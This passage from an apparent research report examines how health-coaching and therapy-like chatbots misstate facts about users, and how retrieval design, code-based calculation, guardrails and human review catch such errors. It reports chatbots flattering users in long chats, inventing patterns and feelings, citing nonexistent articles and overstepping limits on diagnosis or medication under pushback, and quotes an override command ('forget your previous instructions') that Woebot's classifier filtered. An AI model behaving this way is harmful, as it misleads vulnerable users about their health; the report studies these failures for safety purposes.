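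Recent models still flatter users in longer chats. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave 16 models real conversations to continue and checked their replies for undesirable behaviour, including flattery. Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks (20%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (24%). Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 ranked much lower in these conversations than on opening messages, partly because their tone became more flattering. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5. These checks cover conduct, so a failed check doesn't mean the reply contained a false statement.

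### Searching on the right question

Jung and colleagues proposed several fixes but did not test them. One is to search using only the user's latest question. This would probably have helped with the question they used, which made sense on its own. It would fail when a user of the sleep app asks about melatonin and then writes "How much should I take?", because the second message doesn't name the drug.

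Handa and Azad found that searching on the latest message alone reduced answer quality by 16.3%, compared with 11.7% for searching on all the user's messages. Using only the latest message did worse with six of the seven search methods. The test favours keeping the history, though, because every earlier message contained a clue to the answer. In Jung's experiment the earlier messages were about other questions, and in coaching they may be about anything.

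A common compromise is to have a language model rewrite the latest message so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "How much should I take?" becomes "recommended melatonin dose", and the search uses only the rewritten version. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a research competition on retrieval in conversations, prompts the model to use earlier messages only to work out what the latest one refers to, and to add no facts. Another entry, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), searched on the user's original words together with the rewritten version, which worked better than either alone.

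Rewriting a user's message as a formal question can also make search worse, as it did in *MemUse* (2026) when a chatbot searched its records of past chats with the same person. A casual message resembles an old chat more closely than a formal question does. A coaching service that searches both leaflets and past chats may therefore need to search the leaflets with a rewritten question and the chats with the user's own words.

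### Separating, checking and restarting

Jung and colleagues also recommend storing the conversation separately from the retrieved documents, so a developer can control what goes into each step. The search would use the latest question, and the model would receive the question, the retrieved passages and as much of the conversation as it needs.

Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with all the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Of 595 conversations that had failed, 303 now succeeded, but of 1,329 that had succeeded, 195 now failed. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed if the conversations had been rerun unchanged. The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100, and with DeepSeek V3.2 it fell by 14.9. Deleting all of a chatbot's replies removes its mistakes but also its useful work, such as a sleep plan the user has already agreed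 to, so it is hard to decide how much to delete.

Another proposal is to check every answer against the source documents before sending it, and to look up doses and recommendation classes in a separate database. The check should cover the whole approved collection. In Jung's example, a check against only the latest passages would have blocked the two true labels, while a check against the full guideline would have confirmed at least the Class IIb label.

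Such a check would not reliably catch a chatbot that withdraws emergency advice, because its reassurance may well match a leaflet, for example one stating that babies have quiet periods. A service could instead record that the chatbot has advised urgent care and block any reply that withdraws that advice unless the user has given new medical information. Mittal and colleagues revised their chatbots' prompts and software over two to four rounds of testing, and recommend this kind of simulated conversation as standard practice before launch.

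The simplest repair is to start again. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new conversation. They also tested two automatic versions within the same chat. One restated all the user's information in a final message, and the other repeated it with every new message. These are the average scores on four tasks:

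| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, repeated with every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but a program can't know which message will be the last. Repeating everything each time is more practical but recovered less than a fifth. Both methods left the wrong answers in the conversation, which may be why a fresh start works better.

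With retrieval, how much a final restatement helps depends on the search method. Handa and Azad found that the restatement recovered nearly all of the loss, or more, for three methods that first pick out names and key terms from the question. For the other four, including the ordinary vector search that many RAG chatbots use, it recovered only 7% to 39%.

A service can also summarise long chats automatically. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, describes a system that condenses the history in the background while the user keeps chatting. However, a summary can preserve an error or lose a fact. If it records the mistaken 20 mg of melatonin as the user's agreed dose, every later reply starts from that mistake, and if it omits the blood thinner, the chatbot can no longer warn about it.

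Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to information that arrives in pieces as they would if they had received it all at once. After this training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The method needs no stronger model as a teacher, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a coaching service that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

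## Studies of coaching apps that use personal data

A coaching app that reads a user's diary or smartwatch data can make mistakes that checking against a medical library would not reveal. Suppose the user of the invented sleep app went for a walk on four days last week. They rated their sleep after those days 4, 2, 4 and 3 out of 5, and after the three days without a walk 3, 4 and 3. The chatbot writes that they sleep better on days when they walk. This is false, because their average rating was 3.25 after walking and 3.33 otherwise. But the leaflets may well recommend exercise for better sleep, and a sleep specialist would probably find the statement reasonable.

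This error, like the miscounted nights in the melatonin example, can be found only by checking the user's own records. A better library wouldn't help, and outside reviewers often can't see those records for privacy reasons. The error can also change what the user does. Someone who reads that evenings with friends lead to bad nights may stop seeing friends. Even a chatbot that describes the diary accurately can be wrong about the user if the diary is wrong, for example because the user forgot to log a bad night.

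### A diary app for people affected by cancer

Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, counted errors of this kind in Healthy Chronos, a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer or its treatment. Users score their mood, sleep and energy from 1 to 5, log hours of work, exercise and social activity, and tick off goals such as resting for half an hour. They can then ask questions about their data, such as how to sleep better.

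A system called COACH answers questions by first searching pages about cancer and lifestyle on kanker.nl, a Dutch cancer information site, and selecting the four most relevant passages. It then gives GPT-4o the passages, the question and a table of up to three weeks of diary entries. GPT-4o finds patterns in the diary by reading this table. The prompt explains the table's columns and, for common topics such as fatigue, lists which ones to consider. It also instructs the model to be brief and empathetic, to give no medical advice, and to keep its analysis of the diary separate from its advice.

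The team's method for evaluating such a system, QUORUM, combines three points of view. Users and specialists gave ratings from 1 to 5, and two developers, both co-authors of the paper, checked individual statements.

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users | One reply each about their own diary | Fits my situation 3.9, will follow the tips 3.9, tone 4.3, length 4.2 |
| 6 specialists from kanker.nl | 50 replies, each read by two of them | Advice is correct 4.0, tone 3.7, length 4.0 |
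| 2 developers | 66 claims about users' data, from 10 replies | 79% consistent with the data, 97% based on the relevant data |
| The same 2 developers | 31 statements of advice, from the same replies | 22% not traceable to the retrieved passages |

### Patterns that were not in the data

The 79% corresponds to 52 of the 66 claims, so 14 were wrong or too strong, an average of between one and two per reply. If errors were spread at random, about four in five replies would contain at least one. Errors may instead cluster in certain replies, which would leave more replies without any. With only 66 claims, the observed error rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 33%.

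Most of the errors were overgeneralisations, in which the pattern was too weak to support the model's claim or had strong counterexamples in the diary. The paper's example is a common-sense pattern, like the link between walking and sleep above. In other cases, the pattern COACH reported did not exist.

A better search of the diary would have prevented few of these errors. The model used the relevant columns for 64 of the 66 claims, so at least 12 of the 14 faulty claims were wrong conclusions drawn from the right data. The prompt may have contributed by listing which columns to consider together for fatigue, which could have biased the model toward finding a relationship between them.

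The developers found fewer serious problems in the advice. Under their strict rule, any detail missing from the retrieved passages counted as a hallucination. If the passages recommended protein-rich food and the reply suggested nuts and yoghurt, that suggestion counted as one. When they allowed harmless elaborations like this, the hallucination rate fell from 22% to 11%, or about three statements. The remaining faults included remarks about the user's diary, which the prompt had forbidden in the advice.

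The developers found no wrong or harmful advice among 31 statements, but with a sample that small, harmful advice could still make up as much as a tenth of COACH's output. Advice that is generally sound can also be wrong for a particular user if the model has misread their diary.

Ng and colleagues report the false patterns under faithfulness and use "hallucination" only for errors in the advice. Under this report's definition, both are hallucinations. The hallucination rates of 22% and 11% for COACH therefore exclude errors about users.

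### Good ratings for replies with errors

In their comments, neither the users nor the specialists pointed to serious errors in the patterns, and none of the complaints the paper describes is about a false pattern. Ten of the 19 users left comments. Four wrote that the reply described their situation very well, and two that the references to their own diary made the advice more valuable. Others complained of a poor fit. For example, COACH had advised one user who found social activities tiring to seek help from friends and family.

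The survey asked users whether the reply fitted their situation, not whether each claim was true. Few people remember three weeks of scores, and a pattern that fits common sense is easy to accept. Ng and colleagues suggest that users may check less when a reply agrees with what they already believe, and also mention automation bias. The users may have received better replies than the ten the developers checked. But they rated their intention to follow the tips 3.9 on average, which suggests that many would act on a reply without checking it against the diary.

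The specialists couldn't see the diaries because the team did not want to share users' private data, so their score of 4.0 for correctness covers only the advice. Five of the six praised the references to diary data even though they couldn't check them, but some warned against generalising from too few entries. The score also varied between specialists. The two who gave half of the ratings averaged about 4.5 for correctness, while the other four averaged about 3.6.

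A service that relied on user surveys and on experts who read only the replies could miss faults in one claim out of five. Reviewers need to see the user's data next to the reply. Even then they may overlook errors, a possibility that experiments on reviewers' attention test directly.

### How often the two developers agreed

The developers had the diaries, the retrieved passages and a list of definitions for ambiguous words, and they still disagreed about which items were faulty. Their overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly agreed on sound items but not on faulty ones:

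| Question | Agreement on sound items | Agreement on faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim consistent with the diary? | 85% | 48% |
| Did the model use the relevant data? | 96% | 0% |
| Can the advice be traced to the passages? | 89% | 44% |

The usual formula for agreement on faulty items counts each item that both people flagged twice, then divides by the total number of flags. For claims about the diary, the published percentages fit 6 claims that both developers flagged and 13 that only one did:

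agreement on faulty items = (2 × 6) / (2 × 6 + 13) = 48%

On these numbers, the error rate would be about 10% counting only the faults both developers saw, and about 30% counting those that at least one saw. The developers arrived at the published 21% by resolving their disagreements through discussion. Another pair of reviewers could reasonably have arrived at a different figure.

The developers disagreed partly because of vague wording, such as "the last few days" or a claim that scores were "often" in a certain range. A service could reduce this problem by having its chatbot give counts, such as "You slept badly on 9 of the past 14 nights", which a user can check in the diary.

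### A seven-week nutrition trial

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, tested a diet-coaching chatbot in daily life. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions, and 81 people completed the seven-week trial in mid-2024. In every version, ordinary code read the participant's food diary and produced messages about calories and nutrients from templates. The first version sent these messages unchanged. The second used Llama 3 8B to reword them, and the third also offered counselling from a copy of that model trained on supportive replies.

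Neither use of the language model consistently improved diet, mood or engagement. The trial did not measure the accuracy of the messages. Participants rarely reported hallucinations, but the COACH results suggest that this is weak evidence that hallucinations were rare.

Participants complained about inaccuracies that came from the food diary. The chatbot checked the previous day's entries each morning to try to prevent these. It asked the participant to check the entry if, for example, the total was less than half or more than twice the calorie goal, or the diary listed over a kilogram of one food. Checks like these can remove some errors before the data reaches a language model.

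The counselling feature had a safeguard against false statements about users' feelings. When a participant described a problem, the chatbot restated it and asked whether it had understood correctly. It offered comfort and suggestions only after the participant accepted the restatement. In the sleep example, this step would let the user reject the invented claim that they dreaded bedtime, which no diary could disprove. The trial did not test this step separately. Leaving the food diary out of the counselling avoided false claims about what people had eaten, but some participants found the advice too general.

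### The Bloom activity coach

Bloom is an iPhone app that encourages physical activity. Its chatbot, which uses GPT-4o, plans the week with the user and comments on data from their Apple Watch (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2026). When the chatbot needs data, a program on the phone retrieves it and returns a summary, so the model doesn't have to add up the raw readings. The model still interprets the summary, describes trends and relates them to the user's goals.

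An automated judge screens each message for five kinds of harm, one of which is inaccurate or out-of-scope advice. If it flags a message, the model rewrites it before the user sees it. To test the judge, ten outside researchers wrote 100 examples, 20 for each kind of harm. The judge caught all ten messages they had labelled as harmful for inaccurate advice, but ten is too few to show that it rarely misses one. The researchers had also mislabelled 7 of the 100 examples, each time marking a harmful message as safe.

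Each example contained a user's message and a reply but no watch data, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would detect a wrong step count or an invented trend.

In a four-week field study, 26 people used Bloom and 28 used a version without a language model. Both groups became more active, by an average of 1,680 steps a day, with no clear difference between them. People with the chatbot reported a larger increase in their belief that their activity was good for their health. One participant especially liked the summaries because they made the data understandable. A summary can have this effect even if it is wrong, and the study measured activity, attitudes and app use, which do not show how often the summaries were correct.

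### What a review of 38 studies covers

*Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 38 studies of chatbots for diabetes, obesity, high blood pressure and heart disease, including the papers on Coach Iris and Kelly's diabetes chatbot. It describes how the chatbots work but gives no combined figure for accuracy. Half of the studies were technical evaluations, many of which used simulated patients or test questions.

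Every chatbot that helped users record their behaviour or its results used fixed rules to do so. But of the 13 chatbots that gave feedback on behaviour, 9 relied entirely on the language model for it and only 3 used rules alone. So the usual design collects personal data reliably but leaves a model to interpret it, which is where COACH made most of its errors about users.

Sixteen of the 38 studies fully described their safety mechanisms or human oversight, and 15 did not describe them at all. Almost none reported systematic monitoring of harmful events or near misses. This makes it hard to tell from the literature how often coaching chatbots misdescribe their users in practice.

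### Letting code do the counting

A developer can have a separate program do the calculations instead of the model. In the sleep app, the program would select the past week's entries, count the nights with early waking, and give the model only the result, such as "early waking: 2 of 7 nights". The model would then put this into a friendly sentence. Because the model doesn't receive the rest of the diary, it has less material to build a false pattern from.

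The program can also check whether a pattern is strong enough to mention. The developer might require at least five nights of each kind and a difference of at least one point. In the walking example, the program would pass no pattern to the model, because it would find only four nights after a walk and three without one, and a difference of less than a tenth of a point in the wrong direction.

A program can do the arithmetic correctly and still report a coincidence. A diary that tracks ten things contains 45 possible pairs. If each unrelated pair has a 5% chance of looking like a pattern, a program that checks them all will find about two false patterns in an average diary. The more pairs it checks, the stricter its rule for what counts as a pattern has to be. Even a real link between walking and better sleep doesn't show that walking caused the better sleep, so the program's message shouldn't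 imply that it did.

Li and colleagues partly tested whether a model can rephrase such results without changing them. Before the trial, 20 people compared 11 template messages with their reworded versions. Four reported that the numbers in one message had changed. One of them said the user's progress toward a protein goal was 60% in the original and 40% in the reworded version. The model may have confused reaching 40% of a goal with falling 40% short of it. The other 16 readers did not report the change, and 14 of the 20 preferred the reworded message.

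A filter that only looks for unfamiliar numbers, like the one in the hospital system described earlier, could miss this mistake if both numbers were in the original. A safer method is to have the model write a sentence with a gap and the program fill it with a complete phrase, such as "60% of your protein goal", so that the number stays with its meaning. The service would still have to check the finished text, because the model could contradict the phrase elsewhere in the message.

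Rewording can also change the meaning of a message that contains no calculation. With an early prompt, the model reworded a notice that a trend analysis needs at least three days of data, telling the user instead to allow three days to get into the swing of things. The team then reduced such errors by adding the purpose of each message to the prompt.

Fixed calculations only answer questions that the developer has anticipated. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) instead let their health coach's model run code on data that users had uploaded from their phones and watches. In a pilot with seven students, 80.7% of the code runs succeeded, meaning that they finished and produced a labelled table or chart. A run failed if it crashed, used the wrong part of the data or showed no chart. Missing charts were a leading cause of failure,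 so the 19.3% failure rate does not measure how often the coach gave wrong figures.

The coach also used its tools less as conversations went on, from up to 70% of replies between the fifth and tenth turns to 26% from the fifteenth turn onwards. Users may have asked fewer questions about their data by then. If they hadn't, the model was answering more of those questions without a calculation, and a service should require a calculation whenever a reply contains a figure about the user.

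None of these measurements compares the rate of false claims with and without code. A direct test would give the same diaries and questions to two versions of a chatbot, one that reads the table and one that receives calculated results, and have people check every claim against the data. COACH and Bloom used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the nutrition chatbot used a small model from the same year. Newer models would probably miscount less often, but they could still treat a weak pattern as a firm one.

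A developer could avoid the wording problem by sending only fixed sentences, but users tend to find these less helpful. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people daily messages about physical activity for four weeks. Participants first wrote a short reflection on their situation, then received either a template or a message that a language model had adapted to them. They rated the adapted messages as substantially more helpful, but the study did not measure accuracy.

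In the nutrition trial, by contrast, rewording did not clearly increase engagement. This may be because the reworded messages contained the same information as the templates, while the messages in the activity study responded to what people had just written. Interviews in the activity study also suggested that participants valued this acknowledgement. A coaching service could therefore use the model to respond to what users write and use code to supply the figures.

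Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar division, using fixed rules for high-stakes decisions and the model for explanation and encouragement. They warn that users see a single chatbot and can't tell which parts come from reliable rules. An app can show the difference by putting calculated figures in a separate box, with the diary entries used to calculate them, so users can check claims about their own week.

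## Trials of therapy-like chatbots in which people read the replies

Two developers checked ten replies from the diary app COACH against users' own records. In two trials of therapy-like chatbots, staff read every reply that the language model wrote, about 2,200 in one trial and probably more than 25,000 in the other. The replies came from real conversations with people who had sought help, and staff read them after they were sent. But the readers were looking for different kinds of error, and neither trial reported how many replies were factually wrong.

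### How Woebot screened messages and replies

Woebot was an app that led users through short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, using scripts written by its staff. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared a scripted version with one that also used a language model. In autumn 2023 they randomly assigned 160 US adults to use one of the two versions for two weeks, and 81 of them got the version with the model.

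The model restated the user's problem, helped the user question a negative thought, and supported a gratitude journal. Participants never dealt with it directly, because each message and each reply went through several checks:

| Step | What it did |
|---|---|
| Classifier for concerning language | Looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or mention of recent harm. If it found any, the program kept the message from the model and offered a list of helplines |
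| Classifier for off-topic messages | Caught unrelated questions, gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions", and steered the user back to the exercise |
| Rules in the prompt | Told the model not to give medical advice, diagnose, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If it couldn't answer, it was to apologise and repeat its request |
| Microsoft's content filter | Screened both the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content |
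| Final check of the reply | Looked for the required format and for words on a banned list |

Before the trial, testers used the system while playing 42 invented characters, each with a mental health history, a current mood and three negative thoughts. They saw no guardrail violations.

None of these steps compares a reply with a source of facts. If the model had told a user that insomnia usually clears up within a week, every check would probably have let the reply through, because it was on topic and inoffensive and contained no advice or diagnosis.

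### What the readers of 2,207 replies looked for

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 replies the model had generated, and the principal investigator settled their disagreements. A reply passed if it gave no advice or diagnosis, used no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question. All of them passed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 700.

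The readers also noted four replies that broke no rule but were still undesirable. Three were in Spanish, all to one user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had said only that they felt "hungover", and the model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

Campellone and colleagues count the Spanish replies as passes in their results but call them a "guardrail break" when discussing the trial's limitations. The replies were harmless in themselves, but they show that the model could switch to a language in which a list of banned English words would be useless.

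The hangover reply is more worrying. It mentioned a good time and happy memories that the user had not described, though someone using a mental health app might have been drinking because they were unhappy. Like the invented dread of bedtime in the sleep example, this is an unsupported statement about the user and counts as a hallucination under this report's definition. The reply passed because the readers' four criteria did not cover such statements.

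The paper's conclusion that no safety-related hallucination occurred is true only if the term means a breach of one of the four rules. The readers did not grade replies for factual accuracy, so the trial gives no hallucination rate in the usual sense.

One other measure comes closer to testing faithfulness. After restating a user's problem, the chatbot asked whether it had understood. Users agreed that it had for 286 of 292 problems (98%) with the language model and for 178 of 258 (69%) with the scripts. This is good evidence that the model was better at following what people wrote, but weaker evidence that its restatements were accurate, because a vague restatement is easy to accept. In the paper's example, the chatbot suggests that a stressful day has left the user feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much".

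The trial was also an easy test for the model. A classifier for concerning language flagged at least 19 messages from 17 participants in the generative group, and the model never saw them, so the 2,207 replies leave out some of the most difficult moments. Participants averaged 267 exchanges with the app but only about 27 generated replies each, so scripts evidently supplied most of the conversation.

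All the authors worked for Woebot Health, which made the app, so the people who judged the replies were colleagues of those who had built the guardrails. Having two people read each reply protects against carelessness but not against a shared interest in a favorable result. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise because the data are confidential. The criteria were simple, though, and the team published the hangover reply when it could have left it out.

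Every participant in the generative group had all the safeguards, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Campellone and colleagues suggest a later study that removes the safeguards one at a time. Without such a study, a developer who copies the whole pipeline doesn't know whether the prompt rules alone would have worked as well, or whether the narrow exercises prevented bad replies.

### Thirteen corrections in the Therabot trial

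Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the US, was much less constrained. It held open-ended conversations, using language models that its developers had trained further on therapy dialogues written or selected by experts. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version expressed suicidal thoughts of its own, and that a second habitually blamed users' problems on their parents. In later tests, more than two years before the trial results came out, over 90% of replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

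Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted participants every day to chat, and for another four they could use it if they wished.

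Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones, as The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains. They did this 13 times, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. These 15 cases mostly seem to concern what participants wrote, so adding them to the 13 would overstate the number of chatbot errors.

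Heinz and colleagues report that participants sent 260 messages each on average, which gives a rough error rate:

replies = 106 participants × 260 messages ≈ 27,600

replies per correction = 27,600 / 13 ≈ 2,100

So staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This estimate assumes that Therabot answered every message with one reply, that each correction concerned a single reply, and that the messages and corrections come from the same period. The published summary gives the usage figures for four weeks, but it also mentions someone who used Therabot on 60 days, so the figures probably cover all eight weeks. If the average of 260 excludes the 5% of participants who never used Therabot, the total falls to about 26,000, which hardly changes the result.

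The most doubtful assumption is that the staff noticed every inappropriate reply. If they missed half, the true rate would be about one in 1,000. Even if they missed none, a count of 13 is compatible, given chance variation, with a true rate from about one in 1,200 to one in 4,000.

One in 2,000 is also the rate of corrections rather than hallucinations. Staff corrected a reply only if they thought it was bad enough to contact the participant, so they may have let through a slightly wrong claim about sleep or a misremembered detail of someone's week. COACH's developers found faults in about one claim in five, but they compared each claim with the diary and counted exaggerations. The difference between the two figures probably reflects what the readers were looking for more than the quality of the chatbots. For the same reason, the drop from almost 10% of replies in the early tests to 0.05%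 in the trial can't all be improvement.

The rate looks less reassuring per user. If the 13 corrections went to 13 different people, then over eight weeks about one user in eight received a reply that staff had to correct. At the same rate per reply, a service that sends 100,000 replies a day would send about 50 that need correcting.

Woebot's perfect record doesn't show that its guardrails worked better than Therabot's looser design. At Therabot's rate, about one of Woebot's 2,207 replies would have needed correcting, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 35%. This comparison is approximate because the two teams applied different standards.

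### What the supervision contributed

Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. After four weeks, depression scores had dropped by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, on a scale where 5 points is a meaningful improvement. These scores do not measure whether the chatbot's replies were accurate.

Staff also followed the participants' conversations and contacted them when something went wrong, so the trial tested Therabot and its supervisors together. It didn't test what a service would offer if it cited the trial but dropped the supervision. Heinz similarly said in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

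Neither trial shows how much human review helped, because neither had a comparison group without it. The count of 13 corrections covers errors that reviewers caught and tried to repair. Participants had already seen the replies, so the benefit of a correction depended on how soon staff contacted them and whether they had already acted on the advice.

Reading every reply also takes a lot of time. At 30 seconds each, which is quick for someone who has to follow the conversation, 27,600 replies take 230 hours, or more than two hours per participant and about 18 hours per correction. A research team can manage this for a hundred people, but a free app with a million users could not.

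### Safeguards in 21 mental health chatbots

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a May 2026 paper by Olisaeloka and colleagues, reviewed studies of 21 chatbots from 11 countries, including Woebot and Therabot. Most of the chatbots were at an early stage of development. Twelve used models that the developers had trained further on selected data, often transcripts of counselling sessions. Nine relied on instructions in the prompt, alone or with other measures, and four retrieved material from a curated library.

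The review describes some human involvement during use for seven of the chatbots, but in several cases it was light:

| Chatbot | Human oversight while people used it |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff supervised every reply |
| VCounselor | Trained counsellors supervised replies in real time |
| ExpandXR | Therapists watched characters in an augmented-reality treatment for trauma and could stop the session |
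| Limbic Care | Clinicians in Britain's National Health Service monitored conversations for harmful replies |
| Clare R | Moderators reviewed content that a filter had flagged |
| Emohaa | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content |
| ComPeer | Researchers stayed in contact with participants |

Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring. Woebot is not in the table because its team read the replies only after the trial ended, too late to help the participants.

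Chatbots that depended mainly on prompts had the most visible failures. HopeBot used GPT-3.5 to take people through a standard depression questionnaire, with prompts that fixed the order of the questions and the scoring. When researchers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. ComPeer, a peer-support chatbot for students, prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step and kept a memory of earlier chats, partly to reduce hallucination, but it still cited articles that do not exist.

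Olisaeloka and colleagues explain that a model's replies are open-ended and that users write things its developers did not foresee. If a prompt fails and there is no other safeguard, the bad reply goes straight to the user. Some of the other chatbots had another safeguard. One Dutch-language chatbot checked each message for high-risk topics before ChatGPT received it. If it found one, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent a fixed text with details of crisis lines, so a language model could not introduce errors.

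This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The review describes only a few failures. Clinicians rated Limbic Care higher with an extra layer of software that interprets messages and supports safety, but the ratings in the review measured overall performance and rapport with users, not how often the chatbot failed. Researchers also find more failures when they look harder. Therabot had a crisis detector, specially trained models and the closest supervision of all, and its team reported 13 inappropriate replies. Many of the other teams reported none, but that may be because no one was reading the replies. Only the Woebot and Therabot studies had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and no study in the review defined what an adverse event involving a chatbot would be.

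The review's authors think having people read every reply is unlikely to work at scale. They suggest using filters and classifiers to pick out risky conversations for people to read.

### A pilot in which clinicians read only alerts

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tried this arrangement with 125 US adults who had at least mild anxiety or depression. From September to November 2025, three successive groups used an early version of the chatbot for two weeks each, and the team paid them to use it for an hour a week. A classifier checked their messages in real time for signs that they might harm themselves or others, or be in danger from someone else. The team made it highly sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases. A clinician read the transcript within two hours of each alert and decided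 whether to telephone the participant.

Ten participants triggered one alert each. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. The clinicians decided that none of the ten needed a call. The self-harm alerts came from people who mentioned death in connection with a panic attack or a loved one, or who felt they were a burden, but had not expressed suicidal thoughts.

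Clinicians had to look at only ten transcripts, which was far less work than reading every message. The typical participant exchanged 157 messages with the chatbot, so the whole pilot produced very roughly 20,000. But a service with 100,000 similar users would receive 8,000 alerts every two weeks, or about 570 a day. The number would probably be higher in practice, because the pilot excluded anyone who had recently had thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

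The pilot shows that clinicians can respond quickly to a small number of alerts. Clinicians received only the conversations the classifier had flagged, so the pilot could not measure how many dangerous messages it missed. None of the ten alerts was a real emergency, so the pilot had no confirmed successes. The authors were employees of Spring Health, the company developing the chatbot.

A more basic limit for catching hallucinations is that the classifier checked participants' messages for danger but did not check the chatbot's replies for errors. If a calm user had asked about melatonin and the chatbot had recommended 20 mg, no alert would have gone out and no clinician would have read the reply. Therabot's staff could catch such advice because they read conversations in which the user was in no apparent danger.

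In a smaller pilot at a Romanian university, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*) gave students a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use between weekly group counselling sessions. They recorded no adverse events or inappropriate conversations. But the 17 students who completed the programme exchanged a median of only 15 messages each, or roughly 250 in total. If the chatbot made errors at the rate staff corrected them in the Therabot trial, there would be an almost 90% chance of seeing none in 250 messages.

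### Users the trials left out

All four studies screened out people at higher risk. Woebot's trial excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Therabot's excluded people with active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The two pilots excluded people with suicidal thoughts or more serious mental illness, and people already in psychotherapy or a similar programme. These precautions are sensible when nobody knows how a chatbot will behave, but a public app can't rely on its users to screen themselves. The error rates therefore come from a lower-risk group than the one a public app will serve.

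Tests that deliberately include high-risk conversations give much worse results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 chatbot conversations on five aspects of handling suicide risk. Of the 1,350 ratings, 24% indicated a high potential for harm. The chatbots rarely missed the risk altogether (1.5% of the ratings on detection). Most of the faults were omissions rather than false statements. The most common serious fault was failing to ask directly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which was recorded in 53% of the ratings on that aspect.

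A test can also leave out the hard cases by accident. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (2026), clinical experts read 48 sessions between a chatbot and artificial users, some of whose profiles included severe depression and suicidality. The experts gave 44 of the sessions the top score for safety. But none of the artificial users said outright that they were thinking of suicide, so the chatbot's crisis procedure never started. The scores are good evidence about ordinary sessions, but not about the crisis procedure.

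### Short use and discontinued models

Two weeks with Woebot or eight with Therabot is short compared with the months people may keep a coaching or companion app. The short duration matters less for one kind of factual drift, because answers in the heart-guideline experiment got worse after only ten exchanges, and the typical Therabot user sent many more messages than that. The conversations were therefore probably long enough for drift to occur, but neither team reports comparing a chatbot's replies with what it had told the same person earlier.

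Measuring drift after a system change requires a different kind of study, one that continues through an update. The Spring Health team modified its prototype between groups of participants, but it measured user experience and symptoms, not whether the content of the replies had changed.

The chatbots in these trials also used models that services no longer use. Woebot's replies came from two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001, which ran on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, the company closed both to new customers in July 2023, three months before the trial recruited its first participant, and planned to switch them off in June 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gives January 2024 as the date for their withdrawal from its own service. The trial results appeared in May 2025. Therabot used versions of Falcon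 and Llama 2, which date from 2023.

Newer models make fewer factual errors on most tests, so a repeat of either trial might well find a lower rate. But they still have the problems that readers in these trials were looking for. When the simulated teenager in the tests by Mock and colleagues pushed back, more than 80% of the chatbots without a safety prompt became more likely to overstep limits on diagnosis, medication or substance misuse. Each trial either took well over a year from first participant to publication or used models that were already that old. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a service that wants to know its current error rate needs people to keep reading its replies.

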